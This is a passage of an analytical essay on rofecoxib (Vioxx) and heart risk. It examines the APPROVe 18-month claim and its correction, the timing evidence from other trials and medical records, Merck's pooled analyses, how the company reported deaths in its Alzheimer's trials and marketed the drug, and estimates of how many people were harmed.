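Bresalier and colleagues compared the two halves of the three-year trial after they had seen the results:

| Period | Group | Patients with a thrombotic event | Patient-years | Rate per 100 patient-years | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | Rofecoxib | 22 | 1,656 | 1.33 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
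| | Placebo | 20 | 1,765 | 1.13 | |
| Months 19 to 36 | Rofecoxib | 24 | 1,403 | 1.71 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| | Placebo | 6 | 1,561 | 0.38 | |

Merck concluded that the risk rose only after 18 months of treatment. The second half of the trial does show a clear increase, but the first half is poor evidence that the drug was safe during those months.

The early confidence interval extends to 2.15, so it includes the near doubling that APPROVe found overall. If rofecoxib had multiplied the risk by 1.92 from the first day, the trial would have had only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in the first 18 months, based on the event rate in the placebo group over the whole trial. Based on the higher placebo rate in those 18 months, the chance would have been about 65%.

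A risk can also begin before two curves visibly separate. The published chart showed the cumulative share of each group that had had an event, so both curves started at zero, and even a constant excess risk would have separated them slowly. At APPROVe's overall rates, rofecoxib would have caused only four or five extra events in the first six months, too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

The late relative risk of 4.45 is due more to a fall in the placebo rate than to a rise in the rofecoxib rate. Between the two halves of the trial, the rate on rofecoxib rose by about 30%, while the rate on placebo fell by two thirds. If the placebo rate had stayed at 1.13, the late relative risk would have been 1.5.

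This fall in the placebo rate is odd, because the participants were getting older. It may be partly due to chance, and people at high risk may have left the trial early. The fall does not invalidate the late comparison, because a placebo group is meant to show changes in the background rate. If the background rate really fell while the rate on rofecoxib did not, the relative risk grew. But that conclusion rests on six placebo events, and if there had been 12, the late relative risk would have been about 2.2.

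If the relative risk had been 1.92 throughout the trial, about 27 of the 42 early events and 19 of the 30 late events would have occurred in the rofecoxib group. The actual numbers were 22 and 24. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a contrast this large between the two periods about one time in 50. That figure exaggerates the evidence for a delay, because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. Still, the contrast is large enough to leave some doubt that chance explains it.

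### The 2006 correction

The published paper also reported a formal test of whether the relative risk had changed over time. Many survival analyses assume "proportional hazards", meaning that the relative risk is the same throughout. To test this assumption, the researchers could fit an equation of this form:

logarithm of the relative risk at time t = a + b × g(t)

If b is zero, the relative risk is constant. The function g(t) determines how the test measures time. If g(t) is time itself, the step from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as the step from month 35 to month 36. If g(t) is the logarithm of time, the step from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as the 18 months from month 18 to month 36.

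The trial's analysis plan specified the logarithm of time, and the paper said the researchers had used it, but they had used time itself, which gave a p-value of 0.01. The specified test gave 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Merck found the error while reviewing follow-up data from the trial, according to The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co corrects APPROVe trial analysis*, and announced it on 30 May 2006.

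The journal published its correction online on 26 June. Errors and Omissions' blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) reproduces the wording. The journal kept the observation that the curves appeared to separate at 18 months, but added that the test for a changing relative risk "did not reach statistical significance". It also removed the statements about an increase in risk after 18 months from the paper's summary and discussion.

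Both versions of the test are mathematically valid, but the logarithm is preferable because the researchers had committed to it before they saw the results. A p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that the relative risk was constant, because a trial with 72 events could easily miss a real change.

Both sides overstated what followed from the correction. Peter Kim of Merck said it had not changed the trial's data or results, and the company stood by the 18-month account. The event counts were indeed the same, but the paper no longer supported the claim that the risk was delayed. The cardiologist Steven Nissen told HealthDay that the paper now said "there is no delay in the risk", but it said only that the trial had not established a delay. CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw* went further and reported that the correction showed a raised risk throughout treatment. The journal's editor, Jeffrey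 Drazen, gave a more accurate summary. According to Reuters, as quoted by Errors and Omissions, he said it was impossible to tell when the risk increased.

### Events after people stopped taking the drug

Nissen made a better argument in a letter that the journal published with the correction. According to HealthDay, he wrote that the curves in a newly released report on APPROVe began to diverge "generally within four to six months". That report included events that the 2005 paper had left out.

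The paper counted events only until 14 days after each person's last dose, so it would have left out someone who stopped taking rofecoxib because of swollen ankles and had a heart attack three weeks later. Two of the investigators, Robert Bresalier and John Baron, replied that this rule explained the difference between the curves and that the later data had not been available when they wrote the paper. The early gap in the new curves was not statistically significant.

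Counting only events during treatment can distort a trial's results if more people stop treatment in one group than in the other, as they did in APPROVe. The journal's statistical consultant, Stephen Lagakos, warned in an accompanying article that this could have biased both the curves and the relative risk.

Suppose the people whose blood pressure rises most on rofecoxib are also the most likely to have a heart attack on it. Many of them will stop taking the drug. Those who remain on it will then be healthier, on average, than those who remain on placebo, so the comparison will understate the harm.

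The uneven departures are a particular problem for the 18-month account because nearly all of the difference arose in the first year, when, according to Merck, there was no added risk. During that year, the number of people still under observation fell by 230 on rofecoxib and 143 on placebo, a difference of 87. By month 30 the difference was 93. According to Physician's First Watch, a newsletter from the journal's publisher, Lagakos concluded that "one could not conclude from the data" that a course shorter than 18 months was safe.

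The best remedy is to follow everyone who joined the trial, whether or not they kept taking the tablets. The investigators tried to do this for at least a year after treatment ended, and got data on cardiovascular events for 84% of participants and on deaths for 95%. Baron and colleagues published the results in 2008 as *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*. Merck funded the analysis and supplied the data. 6abc's *Vioxx risk lingers after stopping drug* reported that the company commented on an early draft but said it had no other involvement.

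The main outcome combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown causes. It occurred in 59 people assigned to rofecoxib and 34 assigned to placebo, a relative risk of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). In the 2005 paper, which used the 14-day rule, the equivalent figures were 34 and 18.

With the longer follow-up, the relative risk did not change substantially over time. Baron and colleagues concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase in risk that persisted for a year after treatment. MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* quotes their warning that "small numbers prohibit detailed conclusions" about when the risk began and ended.

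Fuller follow-up removes one bias but obscures the timing in another way, because over time more of the people assigned to rofecoxib are no longer taking it. If the drug's effect grew with continued use but faded after people stopped, these trends could partly cancel out and make the relative risk look constant. The follow-up is therefore better evidence against a long delay than against a risk that grew.

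The increase in risk in the year after treatment is also uncertain, because it was not statistically significant. A real increase would suggest damaged plaques rather than an effect on clotting alone.

### A trial with a median of seven months on the drug

VICTOR provides a more direct test, because few of its participants took rofecoxib for as long as 18 months. The trial tested whether 25 mg a day would prevent bowel cancer from returning after surgery. It had enrolled 2,434 patients at 151 British hospitals when Merck withdrew the drug. *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* (Kerr, Dunn and colleagues, 2007) analyses the 2,327 who had started treatment. The median time on rofecoxib was 7.4 months.

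During treatment or in the 14 days afterwards, 15 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed thrombotic event, compared with six on placebo. The rates were 1.62 and 0.61 per 100 patient-years, and the relative risk was 2.66 (1.03 to 6.86). More than 90% of the time on rofecoxib fell within the first 18 months, judging by the number of patients still under observation at each stage. If the drug added no risk in that period, the two groups should have had similar rates.

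Half of the events on rofecoxib happened within 157 days of starting treatment, compared with 195 days on placebo. The evidence of early harm is the difference in event rates between the groups. The 157-day figure is weaker evidence, because most of the treatment time in the trial came soon after patients started, so many events would fall early in either group.

That evidence is not strong. Several features of the trial make the result uncertain:

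- The rofecoxib group happened to include more people with diabetes, 8.7% compared with 5.6%. Adjusting for cardiovascular risk factors reduced the relative risk to 2.41, with an interval (0.93 to 6.26) that included no effect.
- Nine patients had possible events that their doctors reported only after learning which treatment they had taken. The committee that confirmed events did not know the treatment, but it could review only the cases it received.
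- When Kerr and colleagues included events up to two years after the trial closed, the totals were 21 and 14, and the relative risk fell to 1.50 (0.76 to 2.94). Most of that follow-up came after patients had stopped taking the drug, so a smaller ratio is unsurprising.

### The first weeks of treatment

The cardiologist Eric Topol told HealthDay that four other trials, VIGOR, VICTOR, ADVANTAGE and study 090, showed a risk beginning in the early weeks. Study 090 had the shortest treatment, six weeks, during which 978 people with osteoarthritis of the knee took either 12.5 mg of rofecoxib a day, an older NSAID called nabumetone, or placebo.

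Topol and Nissen had drawn attention to study 090 five years earlier. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, took its results from Merck's submissions to the FDA, along with those of study 085, a trial with nearly the same design. The table gives the serious cardiovascular events in each:

| Trial | Rofecoxib 12.5 mg | Nabumetone | Placebo |
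|---|---|---|---|
| Study 090 | 6 of 390 patients (1.5%) | 2 of 392 (0.5%) | 1 of 196 (0.5%) |
| Study 085 | 1 of 424 (0.2%) | 2 of 410 (0.5%) | 0 of 208 |
| Both | 7 of 814 (0.9%) | 4 of 802 (0.5%) | 1 of 404 (0.2%) |

Study 090 looks worrying on its own, but there is no good reason to consider it without study 085. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves noted that the two trials had too few events for a meaningful comparison.

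Study 090 was published in 2006 as *Treatment of patients with osteoarthritis with rofecoxib compared with nabumetone* (Weaver, Messner and colleagues, 2006). It recorded five confirmed thrombotic events on rofecoxib and one on nabumetone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five events among 390 people in six weeks is a rate of about 11 per 100 patient-years, seven times the rate on rofecoxib in APPROVe, even though study 090 used half the dose. The patients in study 090 may have been at higher risk, but chance probably accounts for much of the difference. The study gave researchers a reason to look for an early risk but could not establish one.

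Medical records contain far more early heart attacks than any of these trials do. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction with NSAIDs in real world use* (Bally, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2017) combined the individual records of 446,763 people from Quebec, Saskatchewan, Finland and Britain. Of these, 61,460 had had a heart attack, and the study compared their NSAID use with that of similar people who had not.

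The results are odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when an event is uncommon. The reference group is people who had used no NSAID in the past year. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Use of rofecoxib | Odds ratio for a heart attack (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days, any dose | 1.58 (1.07 to 2.17) |
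| 8 to 30 days, up to 25 mg a day | 1.27 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 8 to 30 days, over 25 mg a day | 2.65 (1.46 to 4.67) |
| More than 30 days, up to 25 mg a day | 1.35 (1.17 to 1.62) |
| More than 30 days, over 25 mg a day | 1.56 (1.09 to 2.18) |
| Stopped 1 to 30 days ago | 1.18 (0.95 to 1.50) |
| Stopped 31 to 365 days ago | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.12) |

Bally and colleagues estimated a 99% probability that the risk of heart attack was raised in the first week of use. They found no sign that the risk was higher after a month of use than during the first month. One possible reason is that the most vulnerable people have their heart attacks soon after starting the drug, so the remaining users are hardier. The odds ratio can then fall with time even if the drug stays just as dangerous to each person.

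The first-week result is less certain than that probability suggests, because people start painkillers when something is wrong. An infection or a flare of arthritis might itself raise the risk of a heart attack, and some people may take a painkiller for chest or shoulder pain that is the first symptom of a heart attack. Adjusting for age, diabetes and other long-term conditions would not remove this problem. The first-week odds ratio was also about 1.5 for ibuprofen, diclofenac and naproxen. Either all these drugs act on the heart within days, or something else about starting a painkiller explains part of the increase.

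The effect of dose is harder to explain this way. Between 8 and 30 days, the odds ratio was 2.65 on more than 25 mg of rofecoxib and 1.27 on lower doses. Even if people in more pain take higher doses, that seems unlikely to account for so large a difference.

Two other studies of medical records suggested an early risk. In one, which Bresalier and colleagues mentioned in their 2005 paper, people aged 65 or over had a raised risk during their first 90 days on rofecoxib but not afterwards, the reverse of the pattern in APPROVe. In the other, a McGill University study that HealthDay reported, a quarter of the rofecoxib users who had a heart attack had it within 14 days of their first dose. That proportion means little by itself, because many people took the drug only briefly.

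### Delayed, constant or growing?

We can compare the evidence with three hypotheses: rofecoxib added no heart risk until about 18 months, it multiplied the risk by the same factor throughout, or it raised the risk early and then raised it further.

An 18-month delay is very hard to defend at 50 mg a day. No patient in VIGOR took part for more than 13 months, so a delay that long would mean the whole difference in thrombotic events came from chance, implausibly strong protection from naproxen, or both. Bally and colleagues also found a high odds ratio within a month of starting high doses, which suggests an early risk.

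The evidence at 25 mg is more mixed. VICTOR, the full follow-up of APPROVe and the medical records all suggest an early risk. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled earlier trials and found no clear link between a trial's length and the relative risk. The best evidence for Merck's position comes from two trials in elderly people in its Alzheimer's programme. Over a median of about 14 months, fewer patients had a serious thrombotic event on rofecoxib than on placebo.

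Including the two Alzheimer's trials changes the average a great deal. A rough pooling of VICTOR with the first 18 months of APPROVe gives a relative risk of about 1.5 (interval 0.9 to 2.5). Adding the Alzheimer's trials lowers it to about 1.0 (0.7 to 1.4). But the results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the average may not describe the risk in any of these patient groups. Even a harmless drug would rarely do as well against placebo as rofecoxib did in the Alzheimer's trials.

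A constant near doubling of risk at 25 mg fits the long follow-up of APPROVe well, but it predicts more early events on rofecoxib than APPROVe recorded during treatment, and many more than the Alzheimer's trials recorded. A smaller early risk that later grew fits these results better. We would also expect that pattern if rofecoxib both encouraged clots and damaged plaques. However, this hypothesis fits partly because it allows almost any early risk and almost any later one.

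On balance, the evidence suggests that the extra risk began within the first months. This evidence is strong for the 50 mg dose and moderate for the 25 mg dose. It is unresolved whether the risk then grew. ViP, the six-year trial in men, was the trial most likely to settle this, but Merck stopped it when it withdrew the drug.

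## Could the risk have been established before 2004?

By the end of 2000, the trials had given good reason to suspect that rofecoxib caused heart attacks but had not established that it was worse for the heart than placebo. In April 2001, Merck found a large excess of deaths among patients taking rofecoxib in its Alzheimer's trials. The company gave the FDA a less alarming count that July and did not submit the full figures until 2003.

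### Pooling the trials as they reported

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. The usual method averages the logarithms of their relative risks, giving more weight to more precise trials:

logarithm of the pooled relative risk = sum of (weight × logarithm of each trial's relative risk) ÷ sum of weights

Each trial's weight is 1 ÷ (standard error)², so a trial with few events gets little weight. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation each time a new trial's results become available, which shows what someone could have known at each date.

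Jüni, Nartey and colleagues published such an analysis, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), five weeks after the withdrawal. They found 18 trials, all sponsored by Merck, that compared rofecoxib with placebo or an older NSAID in people with arthritis or back pain. They counted heart attacks and dated each trial by when its data first went to the FDA, a conference or a journal.

| Trials included | Patients | Heart attacks | p-value |
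|---|---|---|---|
| All before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.86 |
| With VIGOR | 13,269 | 40 | 0.07 |
| With study 090 | 14,247 | 44 | 0.03 |
| All by the end of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.01 |
| All by the end of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

The relative risk was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33) by the end of 2000 and barely changed afterwards. It was similar in trials shorter and longer than six months (p = 0.82 for the difference). Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

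That conclusion depends heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. By a rough calculation, removing it lowers the relative risk at the end of 2000 to about 1.5, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.3. There is no good reason to ignore VIGOR, which was the largest trial and had independent committees to confirm events. But including it brings back the uncertainty about whether naproxen protected the heart.

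Jüni and colleagues gave two reasons to think that naproxen was not the explanation. One was that the relative risk did not differ significantly between comparison treatments (p = 0.41):

| Rofecoxib compared with | Relative risk of heart attack (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) |
| Older NSAIDs other than naproxen | 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) |
| Naproxen | 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) |

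This is weak evidence. The estimated relative risk against naproxen was nearly three times the estimate against placebo, and the test was not significant because both estimates were imprecise. The data against placebo alone were compatible with anything from a large reduction in risk to a tripling.

Their other, stronger reason came from pooling 11 observational studies of naproxen, which together showed that it reduced heart attacks by only about 14% (relative risk 0.86, interval 0.75 to 0.99). If that is right, rofecoxib's relative risk compared with no drug would be about 2.93 × 0.86, or 2.5. The Merck-funded studies found more protection than the others.

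However, only one of those 11 studies had been published by the end of 2000. Six more appeared in 2002 and the rest later. So although the heart attacks were on record in 2000, most of the evidence against the naproxen explanation had not yet been published.

### Merck's pooled analyses

Merck had been pooling its trials since 2000 and had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib*, Konstam, Weir and colleagues (2001) combined 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients. They found no excess of cardiovascular events on rofecoxib compared with placebo, and attributed the difference between rofecoxib and naproxen to naproxen's effect on platelets. Weir, Sperling and colleagues (2003) updated the analysis in *Selective COX-2 inhibition and cardiovascular effects*. According to the *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*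 from 2005, a final version with data to June 2003 still showed similar risks on rofecoxib and placebo.

Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues published another cumulative analysis in 2009. They used 30 trials, all placebo-controlled to avoid the naproxen problem. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reported that six of the trials had never been published and came to light only through lawsuits. Those six included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe.

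| Analysis | Data up to | Comparison | Outcome | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jüni | End of 2001 | All | Heart attack | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) |
| Jüni | End of 2001 | All | Heart attack, stroke, or vascular or unexplained death | 1.55 (1.05 to 2.29) |
| Konstam | September 2000 | Placebo | Heart attack, stroke, or vascular or unexplained death | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.38) |
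| Konstam | September 2000 | Older NSAIDs except naproxen | Same | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.55) |
| Konstam | September 2000 | Naproxen | Same | 1.69 (1.07 to 2.69) |
| Ross | December 2000 | Placebo | Any death or thrombotic event | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| Ross | June 2001 | Placebo | Same | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| Ross | April 2002 | Placebo | Same | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| Ross | September 2004 | Placebo | Same | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

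Ross's first figure, though alarming, rests on little data. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests a relative risk of only about 1.25 in the results added over the next six months. By June 2001 the evidence pointed to a modest increase in risk, on the edge of statistical significance. Merck told MDedge that the study's methods were flawed and its conclusions incorrect. All the study's researchers were or had been consultants for people suing Merck.

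### Why the analyses disagreed

The most important difference between the two analyses was that Merck included the Alzheimer's trials and Jüni and colleagues left them out. These trials supplied much of Merck's placebo data because most other placebo groups took part for only a few weeks or months. At that stage, they showed fewer thrombotic events on rofecoxib than on placebo. Merck therefore had better evidence than Jüni and colleagues on how rofecoxib compared with placebo. Its confidence interval excluded a doubling of risk but allowed an increase of more than a third.

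The estimated risk also depended on which outcome was used. When Jüni's group switched from heart attacks alone to Merck's combined outcome of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, their estimate of relative risk fell from 2.24 to 1.55. The trials they analysed showed no increase in strokes (relative risk 1.02), so including strokes diluted the result. Merck chose the combined outcome because its earliest trials had no committees to confirm events, and these events are hard to misdiagnose. That was reasonable, but a combined outcome can understate the danger of a drug that raises the risk of heart attacks and not strokes.

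Ross's group counted deaths from any cause, so their analysis included the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. This probably explains much of the gap between their results and Merck's. Counting all deaths includes any fatal heart attacks recorded as something else, but also deaths unrelated to the heart.

The effect of adjudication is harder to assess. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 3.88 in trials with an outside committee to confirm events, compared with 0.79 in the others. They suggested that misdiagnosed events had hidden the risk in trials without a committee. That could be part of the reason, since random errors in diagnosis tend to make two groups look alike. But the trials with committees included VIGOR and nearly all the other comparisons with naproxen, so the difference may be due more to naproxen than to the committees.

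Jüni and colleagues also suspected that Merck had pooled patients without keeping the trials sufficiently separate. The osteoarthritis trials assigned about three times as many people to rofecoxib as to placebo, while the Alzheimer's trials assigned equal numbers. If analysts merged all the patients, the placebo group would contain a larger share of elderly Alzheimer's patients than the rofecoxib group. Elderly people have more heart attacks, so rofecoxib would look safer than it was. They raised this as a possible explanation but did not show that Merck had made the mistake.

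In February 2001 the FDA's reviewers raised another objection to pooling, telling the agency's advisers that Merck's trials differed too much in length and dose to combine safely. The same objection applies to the later analyses that found harm.

### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck ran three trials to test whether 25 mg of rofecoxib a day could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Protocol 078 enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild memory or thinking problems and lasted up to four years. Protocol 091 enrolled 692 people who already had the disease and lasted one year. Merck stopped protocol 126, which was similar, in March 2001 because 091 had shown no benefit. In 078, more people on rofecoxib than on placebo were later diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

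Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from the lawsuits to trace what Merck knew about deaths in 078 and 091. On 8 April 2001 a company statistician counted deaths by intention to treat, meaning among everyone assigned to each group. The risk of death on rofecoxib was about three times that on placebo. Three months later, Merck sent the FDA a safety report with a smaller gap:

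| Count | Deaths on rofecoxib | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 (3.2%) | 12 of 1,078 (1.1%) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 (2.7%) | 17 of 1,075 (1.6%) |
| Kronmal's analysis of the completed trials | 57 of 1,069 (5.3%) | 29 of 1,074 (2.7%) |

The first two counts differ because Merck used different rules about which deaths to include. In the July report, Merck counted deaths in protocol 078 only up to 14 days after treatment ended, which lowered the rofecoxib count by six and left the placebo count unchanged. For protocol 091, it included deaths in the three months after the trial ended, which added one on rofecoxib and five on placebo. Each rule might be defensible on its own, but both narrowed the gap in deaths between rofecoxib and placebo, and Merck did not give the FDA the intention-to-treat result with these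 counts.

The FDA noticed the excess anyway. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trial's safety board and ethics committees knew of it, and whether they had considered the ethics of continuing 078. Merck replied that the trial had no safety board, and that it had not told the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety problem. It described the differences as "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Slides that Merck had circulated a month earlier for an internal meeting gave the relative risk of death across all three trials as 2.56 (p = 0.001).

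Protocol 078 continued until 2003. During the additional follow-up, 20 more people assigned to rofecoxib died, compared with 12 assigned to placebo. Psaty and Kronmal believe that an independent safety board would have stopped the trial early. That seems likely, because the drug was also failing to prevent Alzheimer's, so participants had little to gain from continuing.

In the *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, Merck argued in its defence that no particular cause of death stood out. It also noted that it had post-treatment follow-up data for fewer than half of the patients in 078, and that this follow-up was longer for the rofecoxib group. Longer follow-up would inflate a simple count of deaths, but it does not explain the difference in rates. Kronmal's figures work out at 2.8 deaths per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 1.3 on placebo. Merck itself reported a significantly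 higher death rate on rofecoxib during treatment, with 36 deaths compared with 19 on placebo.

The causes of death are less clear. Kronmal counted 21 deaths from heart disease on rofecoxib and six on placebo, but also 24 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo from causes other than heart disease and cancer. A drug that acts only by promoting clots in the heart's arteries would not be expected to double those other deaths. Kronmal was a paid expert witness for people suing Merck. Psaty took no part in the lawsuits, though he had testified at the Senate hearing.

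The final data showed no overall increase in confirmed thrombotic events (relative risk 1.01, interval 0.67 to 1.53). The same trials therefore gave Merck both its best evidence that rofecoxib was safe for the heart and a strong reason to doubt that it was safe overall. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that Kronmal's category of heart disease included deaths not caused by clots, such as deaths from heart failure, which was more common on rofecoxib in APPROVe.

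Merck also noticed in 2003 that patients on rofecoxib seemed to have fewer thrombotic events than those on placebo in the first 18 months, but more afterwards. It checked its other trials, found no such trend and attributed the pattern to chance. In 2004, there was a similar late increase in APPROVe. Merck's interpretation was reasonable, because analysts who divide a trial by time will often find a pattern by chance. But few of the other trials lasted long enough to test for a late increase.

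Doctors learned little about these deaths from the published papers. The 2004 paper on trial 091 reported nine deaths among patients taking rofecoxib and two among those taking placebo, and described them all as unrelated to the drug. The 2005 paper on trial 078 gave the number of deaths but no statistical test. Both papers described rofecoxib as generally well tolerated.

### What Merck's sales force told doctors

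The most detailed account of Merck's marketing is *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (2005), by the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman, who drew on more than 20,000 pages of company documents. He did not have similar records from other companies, so he could not say whether Merck's practices were unusual.

In April 2000, a month after the VIGOR results, Merck gave its sales representatives a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card to use when doctors asked about heart attacks. The card left out VIGOR and used the osteoarthritis trials from before approval. Its figures suggested that patients on older NSAIDs were 11 times as likely to die as patients on rofecoxib, and eight times as likely to die from cardiovascular causes. The card didn't give the number of deaths behind these rates.

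Those numbers were tiny. The *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* gives Merck's later count for its osteoarthritis trials as five deaths on rofecoxib and eight on older NSAIDs, a twofold difference in rates. The card also appeared to exaggerate the amount of evidence. It reported 3,595 patient-years, but the conference abstract it cited described 3,595 patients treated for an average of five and a half months. An FDA reviewer told Waxman's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors mortality comparisons from these trials.

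In February 2001 the FDA's outside advisers said that doctors should know about the cardiovascular results of VIGOR. The next day Merck told its representatives not to bring up the trial. If a doctor asked, they were to reply "I cannot discuss the study with you", because the study was not on the label. Waxman points out that the law allowed representatives to discuss safety concerns that were not on the label. Doctors could send written questions to Merck's medical department, but at least one reply repeated the card's mortality figures and left out the placebo column, which showed zero cardiovascular mortality.

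The published report of ADVANTAGE, a trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen, was also misleading. It appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2003 and, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, left out some of the deaths. Jeffrey Lisse, the report's first author, later said that Merck had written the initial draft and that he had relied on the cardiovascular data the company gave him.

In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury lawsuits, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million to end a federal investigation into its marketing of rofecoxib, and to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

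### Who could have known, and when

Doctors had access to the least information. From November 2000 they could read about the heart attacks in VIGOR, and in August 2001 Mukherjee and colleagues warned in a leading medical journal that the data "raise a cautionary flag" about coxibs. But doctors could not see the unpublished trials or Merck's internal count of deaths. In late 2001, a careful doctor had good reason to avoid prescribing rofecoxib to patients with heart disease, but had no reliable estimate of the risk to other patients.

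The FDA could have done much of Jüni's analysis by early 2001, because it already had most of the trial data. The result would have strengthened the case for a warning and for a new trial. But it would not have settled whether rofecoxib was worse than placebo, and the agency's statisticians distrusted pooling trials in this way. By December 2001 the FDA also knew that more patients had died on rofecoxib than on placebo in the Alzheimer's trials, though it did not know how large the difference was when all patients were counted.

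Merck had all the data, including the six unpublished trials. Its chief executive told the Senate that, before APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events, HCPLive reported. His statement agrees with the company's pooled analyses, but it did not cover deaths from all causes, where Merck had found a significant difference in 2001. In November 2004 The Wall Street Journal reported that a senior Merck researcher had described the heart risk as "clearly there" in an email. At least one person at the company therefore took the danger seriously by 2000, but the email adds no evidence that rofecoxib was worse than placebo.

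A large placebo-controlled trial could probably have shown before 2004 whether rofecoxib raised heart risk. Detecting a near doubling of risk would have taken about 3,400 people in each group for a year. VIGOR had enrolled about 4,000 per group in six months, so a trial of similar size begun in early 2001 might have reported in 2002. Recruitment would have been harder with a placebo group, and the trial could have missed a risk that was small at first. Merck considered a trial in patients with acute heart disease but rejected it. The company did not finalise its plan to combine APPROVe with VICTOR and ViP until October 2002, and ViP, the largest of the three, began only in 2003.

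## How many people were harmed?

Rofecoxib probably caused between 20,000 and 70,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The best-known estimate, 88,000 to 140,000, comes from the FDA safety official David Graham and is probably too high. Researchers have to calculate these figures because doctors cannot tell which heart attacks the drug caused.

### The Kaiser Permanente study

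Graham also led a large study of medical records, but his estimate did not come from it. The study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005), used data from Kaiser Permanente, a health plan that insures and treats more than six million people in California.

The researchers identified about 1.4 million members who had filled an NSAID prescription between 1999 and 2001. During 2.3 million patient-years of follow-up, 8,143 of them had a serious coronary event. Of these, 6,635 went into hospital with a heart attack and 1,508 died suddenly from heart disease.

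The researchers matched each case with about four other NSAID users of the same age and sex in the same region. They checked which drugs everyone was taking on the day of the event. If rofecoxib were harmless, a similar share of each group should have been taking it, after adjustment for other risks.

| Rofecoxib dose | Cases | Comparison patients | Odds ratio against celecoxib (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio against past NSAID use (95% confidence interval) |
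|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 68 | 196 | 1.59 (1.10 to 2.32) | 1.34 (0.98 to 1.82) |
| Up to 25 mg a day | 58 | 188 | 1.47 (0.99 to 2.17) | 1.23 (0.89 to 1.71) |
| Over 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.58 (1.27 to 10.11) | 3.00 (1.09 to 8.31) |

Despite the study's size, only 68 of the 8,143 cases were taking rofecoxib. The high-dose result depends on 18 people.

Celecoxib users had slightly fewer events than people who had stopped taking NSAIDs (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.67 to 1.04), so rofecoxib looks worse when compared with celecoxib. If celecoxib was that safe, the second column of odds ratios is the better guide to rofecoxib's risk. But later trials found that celecoxib raises the risk, so both coxibs may have looked safer in the records than they were.

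The records did not include smoking, low-dose aspirin or family history, so Graham and colleagues telephoned a random sample of the comparison patients, and 817 answered. Users of the different drugs gave broadly similar answers, so these factors probably do not explain the results.

People who had an event on a standard dose had taken rofecoxib for an average of 113 days beforehand. The researchers thought this was consistent with a risk that begins early, but the evidence is weak because many people took the drug only briefly.

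### The calculation behind 88,000 to 140,000

In his testimony, Graham said that his larger estimate did not depend on the Kaiser data at all. He took the relative risks from VIGOR and APPROVe, and the background rates from two other studies of NSAID users. The calculation is:

excess events = patient-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

Americans filled about 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions between 1999 and September 2004, and 17.6% of them were for high doses. Graham used a relative risk of 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses. His background rates were 7.9 and 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. If each prescription lasted a month, the result is:

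| | Standard dose | High dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 87.9 million | 18.8 million | 106.7 million |
| Patient-years | 7.3 million | 1.6 million | 8.9 million |
| Relative risk | 2 | 5 | |
| Excess events at 7.9 per 1,000 | 58,000 | 49,000 | 107,000 |
| Excess events at 12.4 per 1,000 | 91,000 | 78,000 | 168,000 |

The published range is about 18% lower, which implies about 25 days of use per prescription, or 7.3 million patient-years in all. That is reasonable, because some people took the drug only when they were in pain or did not finish the packet.

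### How good are the inputs?

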